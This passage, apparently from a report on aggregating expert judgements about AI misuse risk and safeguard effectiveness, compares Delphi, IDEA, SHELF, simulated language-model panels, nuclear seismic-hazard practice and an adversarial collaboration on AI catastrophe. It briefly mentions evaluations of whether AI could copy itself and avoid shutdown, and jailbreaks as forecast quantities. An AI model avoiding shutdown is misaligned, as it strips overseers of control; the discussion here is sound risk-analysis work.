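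For any of these sources, the analyst should fix the questions and collect the forecasts before the test begins, and exclude experts who will take part in it or have seen early results. The developer must also commit to releasing the figures whatever they turn out to be. Otherwise it could influence the experts' weights by disclosing only the tests that its safeguards passed. The analyst needs only counts and times, which can be released without revealing how any attack worked. Drawing the questions from several developers and kinds of attack would make it less likely that one unexpected jailbreak technique determines most of the answers.

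### Rare catastrophes remain unscored

Even a large set of such questions would not test the catastrophe forecasts themselves. The middle half of the panel's forecasts runs from an annual outbreak risk of 0.005% to one of 1%. A year without an outbreak is only 1% more likely under the lower figure than under the higher. Even if the risk stayed constant, it would take about 300 consecutive years without an outbreak to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

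Seed questions also test only part of each expert's distribution. An analyst would need about 1,000 seed questions to expect one true value above a well-calibrated expert's 99.9th percentile, and outcomes above that percentile can account for much of the expected loss.

Red-team results also don't test an expert's views on the number of attempts or the damage, the two quantities that cancel out when effectiveness is calculated in Clymer and colleagues' risk model. An expert could forecast the result of every bounty correctly and still be wrong about both quantities by a factor of a hundred.

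An analyst might therefore apply the seed-based weights only to effectiveness and weight the experts equally on baseline risk. Suppose that in the constructed panel A does best on questions about safeguards, followed by B, C and D, and that they receive the weights calculated earlier. The weighted mean effectiveness is 84%. Multiplying it by the equally weighted mean baseline risk of 0.74% gives a reduction in annual risk of 0.62 percentage points. If the same weights apply to each expert's whole distribution, the reduction is only 0.019 percentage points, because A's very low baseline risk also gets more weight. The two estimates differ more than thirtyfold, and which is better depends on whether skill at forecasting jailbreaks is evidence of skill at forecasting how often people will attempt mass harm.

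## Discussion towards agreement in AI risk panels

Analysts cannot score forecasts of an AI catastrophe against an outcome, but experts can still compare their reasons and change their minds. This process, called behavioural aggregation, changes the experts' distributions before anyone combines them, whereas pooling rules and performance weights leave each distribution as it is. Through discussion, two experts can discover that they read a question differently, or that one knows of evidence the other has missed. They can also converge for worse reasons, such as deference to a confident colleague or reluctance to stand out.

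### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

In a Delphi study, a method that dates from the 1950s, the experts stay anonymous to one another. Each reads the same briefing and privately gives an estimate with reasons. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the estimates and arguments, and the experts revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the analyst reports a mean, a median or another summary of the final answers.

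IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) explain in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that experts first study the question and privately give a best estimate and a range. They then see how their answers compare, question each other's evidence in a facilitated discussion, and privately estimate again. The analyst uses a formula to combine the second estimates. Nobody has to accept a consensus, and *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* adds that the protocol includes techniques to counter dominance and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen.

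SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, also begins with private distributions, but the group then has to agree on a single one. The facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the evidence and hearing the discussion. *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*, a European food-safety assessment, used the method with seven experts and explains that the answer should not be an average or a compromise. An expert can accept the agreed distribution as what the observer would believe and still hold a different personal view. European guidance recommends no more than six to eight experts.

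Of SHELF, Delphi and IDEA, only SHELF is meant to end with one agreed distribution. Answers in a Delphi study often converge, but experts in a Delphi study or an IDEA group may still disagree after the last round. The analyst can then combine their distributions with a linear pool, which preserves part of a dissenting expert's tail. After a SHELF meeting, the only record of that dissent is in the distributions the experts gave privately at the start.

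Agreement can be hard to reach. In another pesticide assessment, *Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides*, three experts proposed new distributions after a round of consultation. Another expert considered the best-supported distribution from that round unreasonable as a consensus. The facilitator added a fifth option with tails between those of the other four, which is close to the compromise that the impartial-observer question is meant to prevent. In *Pain score distribution*, a SHELF study of elbow surgery, the researchers decided that the individual distributions disagreed too much to pool mathematically, so they had the experts agree on one. A linear pool would have shown the disagreement as a wider distribution.

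### Two groups in the Cybench pilot

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used IDEA to estimate the chance of success at one step of a cyberattack, in which criminals who have already phished a large company create and deploy working malware. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% if the criminals had no help from a language model. The experts estimated the chance for criminals using a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty in Cybench, a set of 40 security exercises. The pilot used five of these tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours.

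Nine experts attended a two-hour online workshop in two groups, with people from the same organisation in different groups. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and give a private estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. Two experts left halfway through, and Murray and colleagues excluded two more who had misinterpreted the question. The results therefore cover seven people on the first two tasks and five on the rest. The group means below are calculated from the published individual answers.

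| Hardest task the model can solve | Group A, first estimate | Group A, second estimate | Group B, first estimate | Group B, second estimate | Everyone, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 minutes) | 30% | 28% | 42% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools (42 minutes) | 43% | 42% | 27% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable (2 hours) | 40% | 39% | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail (4 hours) | 52% | 58% | 34% | 33% | 48% |
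| Frog WAF (5.5 hours) | 70% | 72% | 38% | 38% | 58% |

The largest revision came on the first task, where one member of Group B lowered their estimate from 75% to 30%. This revision accounts for most of the fall in the overall mean from 35% to 28%. The expert gave no written reason, but such a large drop suggests that the discussion cleared up a misunderstanding.

On the fourth task, discussion brought the members of each group closer together but moved the groups further apart. Group A's estimates narrowed from 40–60% to 55–60%, and both members of Group B settled on 33%. The gap between the group means grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A had concluded that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model able to solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that the exercises were isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems.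 Each group could have considered the other's argument, but the workshop did not bring them together to revise their estimates.

Discussion also influenced the experts' first answers to later tasks. Before the last task, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether a task resembled a real network and less about how hard it was. Comparing first and second estimates therefore understates how much the experts influenced each other.

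Murray and colleagues averaged the second estimates across both groups and fitted a curve through the results, using a Bayesian method that gives less weight to tasks on which the experts disagreed more. They concluded that the language models of the time raised the criminals' chance of success to 30–35%, and that models able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. The experts gave probabilities without ranges, so the results show how much they disagreed but not how unsure each expert was.

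For the hardest task, the overall mean is 58%, but everyone's final answer was either 38% or at least 70%. Suppose a safeguard stopped criminals from using such a model at all and returned their chance of success to 25%. Its effectiveness at this step would be 65% based on Group A's estimate, 34% based on Group B's and 57% based on the overall mean. Five minutes of discussion per task was little time to resolve such a difference. SaferAI allowed more time between rounds when it used IDEA for the nine-expert ransomware panel in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

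### The MIT Delphi on mitigated and unmitigated risks

Larger panels need a method that works without a meeting. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study at MIT with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three online rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw how others had answered and why, without names. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

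For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody would add AI-specific mitigations, then assuming that organisations and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Saeri and colleagues then averaged the experts' percentages at each level, which amounts to an equally weighted linear pool.

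| Risk | Catastrophe within five years, no new mitigations | With pragmatic mitigations | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The last column is calculated from the averages. For the first three risks, more than half of the probability of catastrophe remains after mitigation. If the annual risk is constant, the figures for dangerous capabilities correspond to a baseline risk of about 4.7% a year and a residual risk of about 2.5%. With mitigations, the average probability also stayed above 10% for environmental harm and for inequality and unemployment. It was at least 5% for all 24 risks.

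These averages may reflect different policies as well as different beliefs, so they do not measure the effectiveness of any particular safeguard. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. When giving the estimates behind the 12%, one expert might have had strict licensing of powerful models in mind, and another only better testing.

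The averages also do not show what individual experts expected. If one expert thought mitigations would cut the risk from 40% to 21%, and another thought it would be 3% with or without them, their averages would be 21.5% without mitigations and 12% with them, the same as the panel's. Paired statistical tests did find that expected severity fell for every risk, so experts widely believed in some benefit. But the tests do not show how many experts expected a large fall in the chance of catastrophe.

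The experts still disagreed a lot after three rounds of feedback, and Saeri and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest in the tails. For dangerous capabilities without mitigations, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is 16.9% to 26.4%. If all 120 experts in that field answered, this width implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points in their probabilities, which is larger than the mean. Many experts must have given probabilities well below the mean and some far above it.

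The pooled percentages are also a poor guide to expected loss, because the top level has no upper limit. A 12% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $12 billion, while a 12% chance of losing $10 trillion is one of $1.2 trillion. Adding up the 24 risks would not give a total either, since a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI. Discussion within the panel would not remove such a bias.

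### Language models in place of experts

A three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz replaced both the experts and the facilitator with language models. They prompted one model to play five specialists, who gave estimates with reasons. A mediator then summarised the answers, and the specialists revised their estimates. Repeating the Cybench pilot with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

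To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results. They hid one AI agent's score at a time and asked the simulated panel to predict it from the others. The predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Using the average of the other scores as the prediction gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The models needed relevant evidence to predict well. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation on two of the benchmarks fell from above 0.9 to below zero.

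However, in these tests Lorenz and Fritz averaged answers from only one round. The tests show that simulated experts can make good estimates, but not that discussion improves those estimates. The simulated experts' stated ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, so the tests give little support for relying on the tails of their distributions.

Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to repeat three studies of human experts, in two rounds each. In the Cybench pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 points from Group A's, while the two human groups were 17 points apart. This does not show that Group A was right, since the model's estimates may reflect the same mistake about the same argument. In the ice-sheet study, both models gave a median sea-level rise of about 65 mm by 2050 under the higher warming scenario, roughly half the human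 panel's 120 mm. By 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

The misread ransom question in the ransomware study led to false agreement. Four of the five Opus 4.1 panellists started from about $165,000, but the fifth read the question correctly and answered $575,000. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one estimate was much higher. In the next round, the fifth panellist cut its estimate to $275,000, saying it was an outlier. A linear pool of the first-round answers would have kept a fifth of its probability near the right value, but the second round removed that share.

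In the GPT-5.1 panel, the one panellist that had read the question correctly kept its estimate and suggested that the others had mixed the size of a payment with the chance of receiving one. The GPT-5.1 and Opus results may differ because at least one GPT-5.1 panellist had spelled out the multiplication in its written reasons, whereas the Opus panellists had mentioned it only in their private reasoning. Feedback is more likely to correct a misunderstanding if those who misunderstood state their assumptions.

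### Discussion compared with plain averaging

Experiments with known answers suggest that discussion can improve human estimates. Hemming and colleagues had 76 people in eight groups use IDEA to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of stranded turtles. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and both improved in the second round, after discussion. Discussion also removed ambiguities in the questions. Some of the improvement could have come from answering a second time, since the study compared earlier answers with later ones.

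*Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) compared discussion with averaging more directly. The researchers put 500 people into online groups of four and asked them general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. The average error of the groups' agreed estimates was 39% lower than that of the means of their members' initial estimates. Individuals also improved a little on questions they had not discussed, but more on those they had.

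In a second experiment with 240 people, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues told some groups to combine their initial guesses and others to break the problem into parts and estimate each one. The groups that broke the problem down were more accurate. Experts assessing an AI safeguard might therefore do better to discuss the number of attackers, their persistence and the chance of a jailbreak before they compare total risks. A Delphi summary that emphasizes the group's mean may encourage them to negotiate over a number instead.

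Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Adolescents show collective intelligence*, 96 of 147 participants had a smaller error with their group's consensus than with their first solo answer. When they answered alone again, only 76 did better than at first. Answers within each group had become more alike, but individuals were about as likely to get worse as to improve. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that earlier research found both benefits and herding, and proposes that the effect depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. *Student progress decision-making in programmatic assessment*, a review, warns that group members may feel more confident in a consensus that is no more accurate.

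One reason for the mixed results may be that some answers are easier to prove than others. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children’s preference for small group discussion* describes findings that one person can correct a mistaken majority when they can demonstrate the right answer. An expert can demonstrate that a colleague misread a question or multiplied by the wrong number, but not that the chance of an AI catastrophe next year is 0.1% rather than 1%. Confidence and status can therefore have more influence on that estimate. Delphi's anonymity reduces their influence, but the Opus panellist still gave way to an anonymous majority.

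### Why convergence narrows the tail

Convergence narrows an equally weighted linear pool by shrinking the part of its variance that comes from disagreement. Suppose each expert keeps a distribution of the same width but moves its mean a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the group's mean. The variance of the pool becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{pool}}=\overline{\sigma^2}+(1-\lambda)^2\operatorname{Var}(\mu_i)$$

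where $\sigma^2$ is an expert's own variance, the bar denotes the average across experts, and $\mu_i$ is the mean of expert $i$'s distribution before the discussion. Moving halfway removes three quarters of the variance due to disagreement. The true value does not appear in the formula, so the pool narrows by the same amount whether the experts are moving towards the truth or away from it.

In the constructed panel, disagreement between the four experts accounts for 85% of the pool's variance for residual risk, measured on a logarithmic scale. The table shows what happens if the experts move towards one another on that scale, as people who think in orders of magnitude might.

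| How far each expert moves | Mean residual risk | 95th percentile | Chance that residual risk exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.57% | 2.6% | 11% |
| Halfway | 0.076% | 0.33% | 1.1% |
| All the way | 0.025% | 0.09% | 0.04% |

The last row is the same as the logarithmic pool, so once the experts fully agree in this way, a linear pool no longer protects D's warning. If the true residual risk is 0.5%, it falls within the original pool's 90% range, but above the pool's 95th percentile after the experts have moved halfway. If the true risk is 0.01%, the same revisions improve the estimate.

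The effect on the mean depends on the scale on which the experts compromise. If they move their medians halfway towards the average on an ordinary scale, the mean residual risk stays at 0.57%, and the chance of exceeding 1% a year rises slightly, to 12%, because A, B and C raise their medians. The chance of exceeding 10% a year still falls, from 0.9% to 0.5%.

Agreement can also raise the estimate. If D knows of a jailbreak that the others have not heard about, they may all adopt D's distribution, which would raise the mean residual risk to 2.1%. The pooled distribution would then be narrower because of evidence. If D lowers their estimate only because the other three gave lower numbers, the panel has learned nothing about the safeguard, but the regulator sees a smaller chance of disaster.

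An analyst can look for this difference by keeping the first-round distributions and asking the experts why they revised them. If experts corrected a misreading or learned of new evidence, that is a good reason to use the later pool. If an expert's only reason is that the group's average was lower, the earlier distribution is a better record of what that expert knows.

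## Keeping experts separate in nuclear safety and AI risk

If experts still disagree after discussion, the analyst can report their judgments separately. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argued for doing this when experts hold different models of the world. The average of two incompatible theories may describe a world that neither theory allows. The analyst also can't treat the share of experts who hold a view as the probability that the view is right. Granger Morgan, who worked with Keith on interviews with climate scientists, has recommended running the analysis once per expert to see whether the conclusion changes.

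### Two estimates of earthquake hazard

Seismic hazard analysis estimates the annual probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. Strong earthquakes are rare in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains, so analysts there depend heavily on expert judgement. In the 1980s the US nuclear regulator paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at 69 nuclear plant sites, and the power industry's research institute, EPRI, made its own estimates for 56 of them. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) report in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that the two sets of mean hazard curves differed significantly at most sites, but the medians were much closer.

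Lawrence Livermore Laboratory used 11 seismicity experts, who estimated where and how often earthquakes happen, and five ground-motion experts, who predicted how strongly each earthquake would shake a site. Sobel explains in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* that the laboratory calculated a separate hazard distribution for each of the 55 pairs of one seismicity expert and one ground-motion expert, then combined the distributions. The laboratory's method had kept experts separate from the start, and its *Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1980) preserved each expert's inputs, assumptions and resulting hazard so that others could review them.

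These records showed the influence of one ground-motion expert, Expert 5, whose models predicted much stronger shaking than the others' and raised the mean hazard. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) plots Livermore's mean hazard for the Savannah River nuclear site with and without Expert 5.

An invented example shows how one expert in five can have such an effect. Suppose four experts put the annual probability of damaging shaking at 0.001% and the fifth puts it at 0.1%. The median is 0.001%, but the mean is 0.021%, about 21 times the other four experts' estimate. If the fifth expert's estimate were instead 100 times lower than the others', at 0.00001%, the mean would be only about a fifth below their estimate.

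The U.S. Department of Energy needed a single mean curve for its own sites. It calculated a "pseudo-mean" correction from the medians and the ratio of the 85th percentile to the median, because these varied less between sites. This avoided a choice between giving Expert 5 a weight of one fifth and leaving that expert out. An expert with a fifth of the weight can still move the 85th percentile, but once that expert's values are above it, raising them further has no effect on it.

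### Why the mean fell when Livermore asked again

Livermore interviewed its experts again in 1992 and 1993. The new answers cut the mean probability of shaking above 0.2 g (a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity) by a factor of 5 to 30. Much of this reduction was unrelated to Expert 5. Updating the seismicity experts' answers alone reduced the mean about fivefold, although their preferred earthquake rates hardly changed. Updating the ground-motion answers reduced it by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site.

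The fault in the seismicity estimates lay in the original questions. Livermore had asked for the two parameters of a standard formula for earthquake rates,

$$\log_{10} N = a - bm$$

where $N$ is the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude $m$, and had asked how uncertain each parameter was. If $a$ and $b$ have standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of $\log_{10} N$ is

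$$\sigma_a^2 + m^2\sigma_b^2 - 2m\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b$$

The middle term grows quickly with magnitude. Budnitz and colleagues point out that high values of $a$ usually go with high values of $b$, in which case the last term cancels much of the uncertainty. Treating $a$ and $b as unrelated loses that cancellation. For example, if their standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.1 and $\log_{10} N$ is normally distributed, the expert's best guess is the same whatever the correlation, but the mean rate of magnitude 7 earthquakes is 4.7 times the median if the correlation is zero and 1.7 times if it is 0.9.

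In the later interviews, Livermore asked the experts directly for earthquake rates at two magnitudes and showed them how their earlier answers compared with the historical record. Sobel reports that all of them were more comfortable with this approach. Removing Expert 5 would have lowered the mean without correcting this error.

Livermore also merged the ground-motion experts' models into one composite and got the same hazard estimates as when it kept them separate. Unlike in the constructed panel, pooling first did not change the estimates, because different people supplied the two kinds of input, so no expert's views on one were tied to their views on the other.

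Even the revised means remained well above the medians, especially for strong shaking. These are Sobel's figures for the Arkansas site, in chances per million per year:

| Peak ground acceleration | Median | Mean | 85th percentile | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 g | 540 | 1,273 | 2,010 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 g | 16.5 | 73 | 114 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 g | 2.3 | 13.7 | 19.9 | 6.1 |
| 1 g | 0.17 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 10 |

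The gap between the mean and the median widens in the tail, where the experts have the least data. Two analysts could therefore agree about ordinary shaking but differ tenfold about the most dangerous shaking, because one reports means and the other medians.

### Representing a scientific community

The disagreement between the Livermore and EPRI studies led their sponsors to set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, whose seven members wrote the 1997 recommendations. Budnitz and colleagues concluded that hazard studies differ mainly because analysts gather and combine judgements differently, and much less because of the science. They asked analysts to represent the views of the whole informed scientific community, of which any panel is only a sample.

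They describe four levels of study. In the first three, one analyst or small team, called the technical integrator, reads the literature, consults specialists and takes responsibility for a distribution that represents the community's views. The fourth level, for the most contentious and important questions, adds a panel of experts and a facilitator, who also has final responsibility for the result.

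The panel's members must act as evaluators of all the competing models, not as proponents of their own. Each expert first gives a personal distribution and then estimates the community's distribution. Budnitz and colleagues don't expect the experts to agree on the science, but they think it is much easier for them to agree on a fair description of their disagreement.

A trial workshop supports this approach. The experts gave diverse answers when asked which single ground-motion model they would use, but remarkably similar ones when asked to spread weights across all the models. Reporting only each expert's favourite model would have exaggerated their disagreement. A panel on AI risk could easily produce the same effect if it asked each member for one preferred scenario instead of a probability for each scenario.

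If the experts cannot agree on a shared view, the facilitator should normally weight them equally, provided they are equally credible, had access to the same data and models, and are a fair sample of the community. The committee criticised earlier studies for deciding on equal weights in advance without checking these conditions.

The committee uses "outlier" to mean an expert whose interpretation is far from everyone else's and who cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. Its example is someone who was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity could strike throughout the north-western United States. If that person were one of five panellists but would find no support among a hundred specialists, the facilitator might give them a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. In the invented example above, this would lower the mean from 0.021% to 0.002%. The linear pool guarantees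 each expert's warning a minimum share of the tail, and the outlier's minimum would shrink twentyfold.

Keith's point about head counts applies here. A weight of 1/100 measures how common a view is, but a view held by one specialist in a hundred may have a much higher or lower chance of being right. Most of the justification for the weight comes from the committee's second condition, that the expert cannot defend the view. Applying that condition requires someone to judge the expert's arguments, so the weight is less neutral than a simple count of supporters would suggest.

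The procedure may also lower risk estimates on average. Budnitz and colleagues see no need to down-weight an expert whose position hardly affects the result, and they note that unusually low estimates seldom affect the mean. Facilitators will therefore spend most of their effort examining unusually high estimates. This saves time, but if unfounded high and low estimates are both common, correcting only the high ones will lower the panel's average.

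The National Research Council reviewed the recommendations and thought their most important message was that choosing experts carefully and facilitating their discussions skilfully improves the analysis. Choosing experts is harder for AI risk because specialists disagree about who belongs to the informed community. Machine-learning researchers, security specialists, biologists and professional forecasters could each belong, and the distribution representing the community would depend on how many of each the analyst included.

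### Molten fuel and the Mark I containment

Some nuclear disputes concern a single physical event. Specialists disagreed, for example, about whether molten core material would melt through the wall of a Mark I containment, the steel enclosure around an older type of boiling-water reactor. In a severe accident, the material could spread across the floor and breach the wall, letting radioactive material escape early. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission included this question among those it put to experts for NUREG-1150, its study of severe accidents at five plants. NUREG-1150 gave the experts equal weight and averaged their cumulative curves, a method called a linear pool.

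If half of such a panel puts the chance of a breach at 95% and the other half at 5%, the average is 50%, the same as if every expert had said 50%. The difference matters when many reactors share the design. If the outcome were down to chance, about ten out of twenty such accidents would breach the wall. If the camps disagree about the physics, about nineteen or about one would, depending on which camp is right.

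The same problem arises when many products share a misuse classifier. If a panel is split over whether attackers can find a universal jailbreak, its estimates of the classifier's effectiveness might average 50%. But the classifier would probably either fail in almost every product or work in almost every product, so using it in more products would not average out the risk.

The split also shows that research could be worth more than further elicitation. *The probability of Mark-I containment failure by melt-attack of the liner*, a 1993 report, added four independent evaluations of the physics, by Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Argonne and Sandia national laboratories and the company ANATECH. The report found that their results had converged enough to consider the issue resolved. Water on the floor was a crucial condition because it cools the melt and helps protect the steel. An operator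 who can decide whether to flood the floor has little use for an average over experts who assume different amounts of water. Separate estimates with and without water would show what flooding achieves.

Budnitz and colleagues describe another way to handle such a dispute. In their example, two experts give different curves because one accepts a piece of evidence that the other thinks irrelevant. The integrator studies their reasons and decides that the evidence is probably irrelevant at very low values but might matter at moderate ones. The combined curve therefore follows one expert more closely at some values than at others, whereas an average would give each curve half the weight at every value. The integrator publishes the combined curve with both original curves and the arguments for each, so that readers can check whether the judgement was fair.

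### Two camps on AI catastrophe

Laboratory experiments cannot settle whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether prolonged argument could bring concerned and sceptical people closer together on the question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, in which 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks on the question in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of these participants.

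A catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls with members of the other camp every two weeks. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views and look for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

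| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics: median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Sceptics: mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | |
| Concerned: median | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Concerned: mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | |

The gap between the medians narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned camp lowered its forecasts. Argument explains only part of this change, since three of the six concerned participants who revised downwards cited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. These three had become more optimistic about future safeguards, which is little evidence of how dangerous they thought AI would be without any. Each forecast is of the risk that remains under the safeguards the participant expects, so two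 people could agree about the baseline risk and still give different figures.

Members of each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle either. They also did not expect events before 2030 to settle much of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair from opposite camps, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average.

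The camps were much closer on other questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The concerned camp's median estimate of the chance of a very bad outcome over the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. Such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The camps differed most on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps.

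These are the different models of the world that Keith had in mind, and a pooled figure would hide them. Every sceptic ended at 2% or below and every concerned participant at 2.4% or above, so the median of all 22 forecasts, 2.2%, falls between the two groups. The mean is about 12%. Both figures depend on the two groups being equal in size. With nine sceptics for every concerned participant and the same group averages, the mean would be 2.8%, and with the proportions reversed it would be 21%. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the participants because they disagreed, so the sizes of the two groups don't show how common each view is.

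Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, whose subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration". It is common for beliefs to shift only a little in such exercises. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with an opponent in this way. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated, often because each side had learned when the other's theory held.

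Some evidence will still arrive by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and domain experts gave 9%. The outcome will show which group judged the pace of AI better, but the small effect of the cruxes suggests that the two groups could still disagree widely about the risk of extinction.

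### Running the decision once per expert

The gap between the two camps' forecasts matters to decision-makers only if it would change their decision. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought that policymakers should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold".

For the constructed panel, suppose a regulator approves a safeguard only if there is at least a 95% chance that the annual residual risk is below a limit. Whether the experts' disagreement matters depends on the limit:

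| Limit on annual residual risk | Experts whose distributions meet it | Does the choice of expert matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A, B, C and D | No |
| 1% | A, B and C | Yes |
| 0.01% | A only | Yes |

At a limit of 10%, even D gives only a 3.6% chance that the residual risk is higher, so the regulator can approve the safeguard without combining anyone's views. At a limit of 1%, only D's distribution would lead the regulator to refuse. The regulator then knows whose reasoning to examine and can commission tests of the jailbreaks that D has in mind. A pooled 11% chance of exceeding the limit would also lead to refusal, but it would not show that one expert was responsible.

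Separate analyses also keep each expert's estimates of baseline risk and safeguard effectiveness together, but they become unwieldy as panels grow. The MIT Delphi study would have needed 272, too many for a regulator to read. Sorting experts into camps makes the task manageable but reintroduces averaging within each camp. The concerned participants' final forecasts, for instance, differed by a factor of more than 20.

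### Weights that nobody states

A regulator has to approve or refuse the safeguard even though the four experts' answers conflict. At the 1% limit, the regulator overrides D by approving it and lets D outweigh the other three by refusing it. Critics of separate reporting argue that the regulator is therefore weighting the experts anyway, and should say how.

The weight that would change the decision is easy to calculate. D gives a 44% chance that the residual risk exceeds 1%, and the other three average about 0.5%. If D has weight $w$ and the others share the rest equally, the pooled chance reaches 5% when

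$$0.437\,w + 0.0054\,(1-w) = 0.05$$

which gives a $w$ of about 10%. A regulator who approves the safeguard is acting as if D deserved less weight than that. People who disagree about D's exact weight may still agree that it is above or below 10%, and then they have no need to settle on a figure.

The same calculation works for the AI camps. Using the mean forecasts, someone who would support strict controls if the risk of catastrophe by 2100 exceeded 1% only has to give the concerned camp a weight of 2.3% to support them. With a 5% threshold, the weight would have to be 19%. To reject the controls at the 1% threshold, they would have to be almost certain that the sceptics are right, not just find them more convincing.

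Unstated weights are also easy to abuse, and publishing them would expose inconsistent use. Without published weights, a developer can cite expert A when arguing that its safeguard works and expert D when arguing that a competitor's model is dangerous. A regulator who weights the experts again for each decision may treat D as credible in one case and as an outlier in the next without noticing.

Still, not every reasonable choice amounts to a set of weights. Suppose a government has three policies, and the total cost of each, including any harm, depends on whether an optimistic or a pessimistic model of AI is right:

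| Policy | Cost if the optimists are right | Cost if the pessimists are right |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | $0 | $10 billion |
| Partial restrictions | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Strict restrictions | $10 billion | $0 |

Partial restrictions never have the lowest expected cost. Whatever weights the government gives the two models, another policy has an expected cost of $5 billion or less, at least $1 billion less than partial restrictions. But partial restrictions limit the worst case to $6 billion, which may appeal to a government that has no idea which model is right and could not survive a $10 billion loss. Such a government would be choosing to limit its worst-case loss, so it should state that rule instead of giving weights, and accept the higher expected cost.

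## Whether the safeguard appears worth its cost under each method

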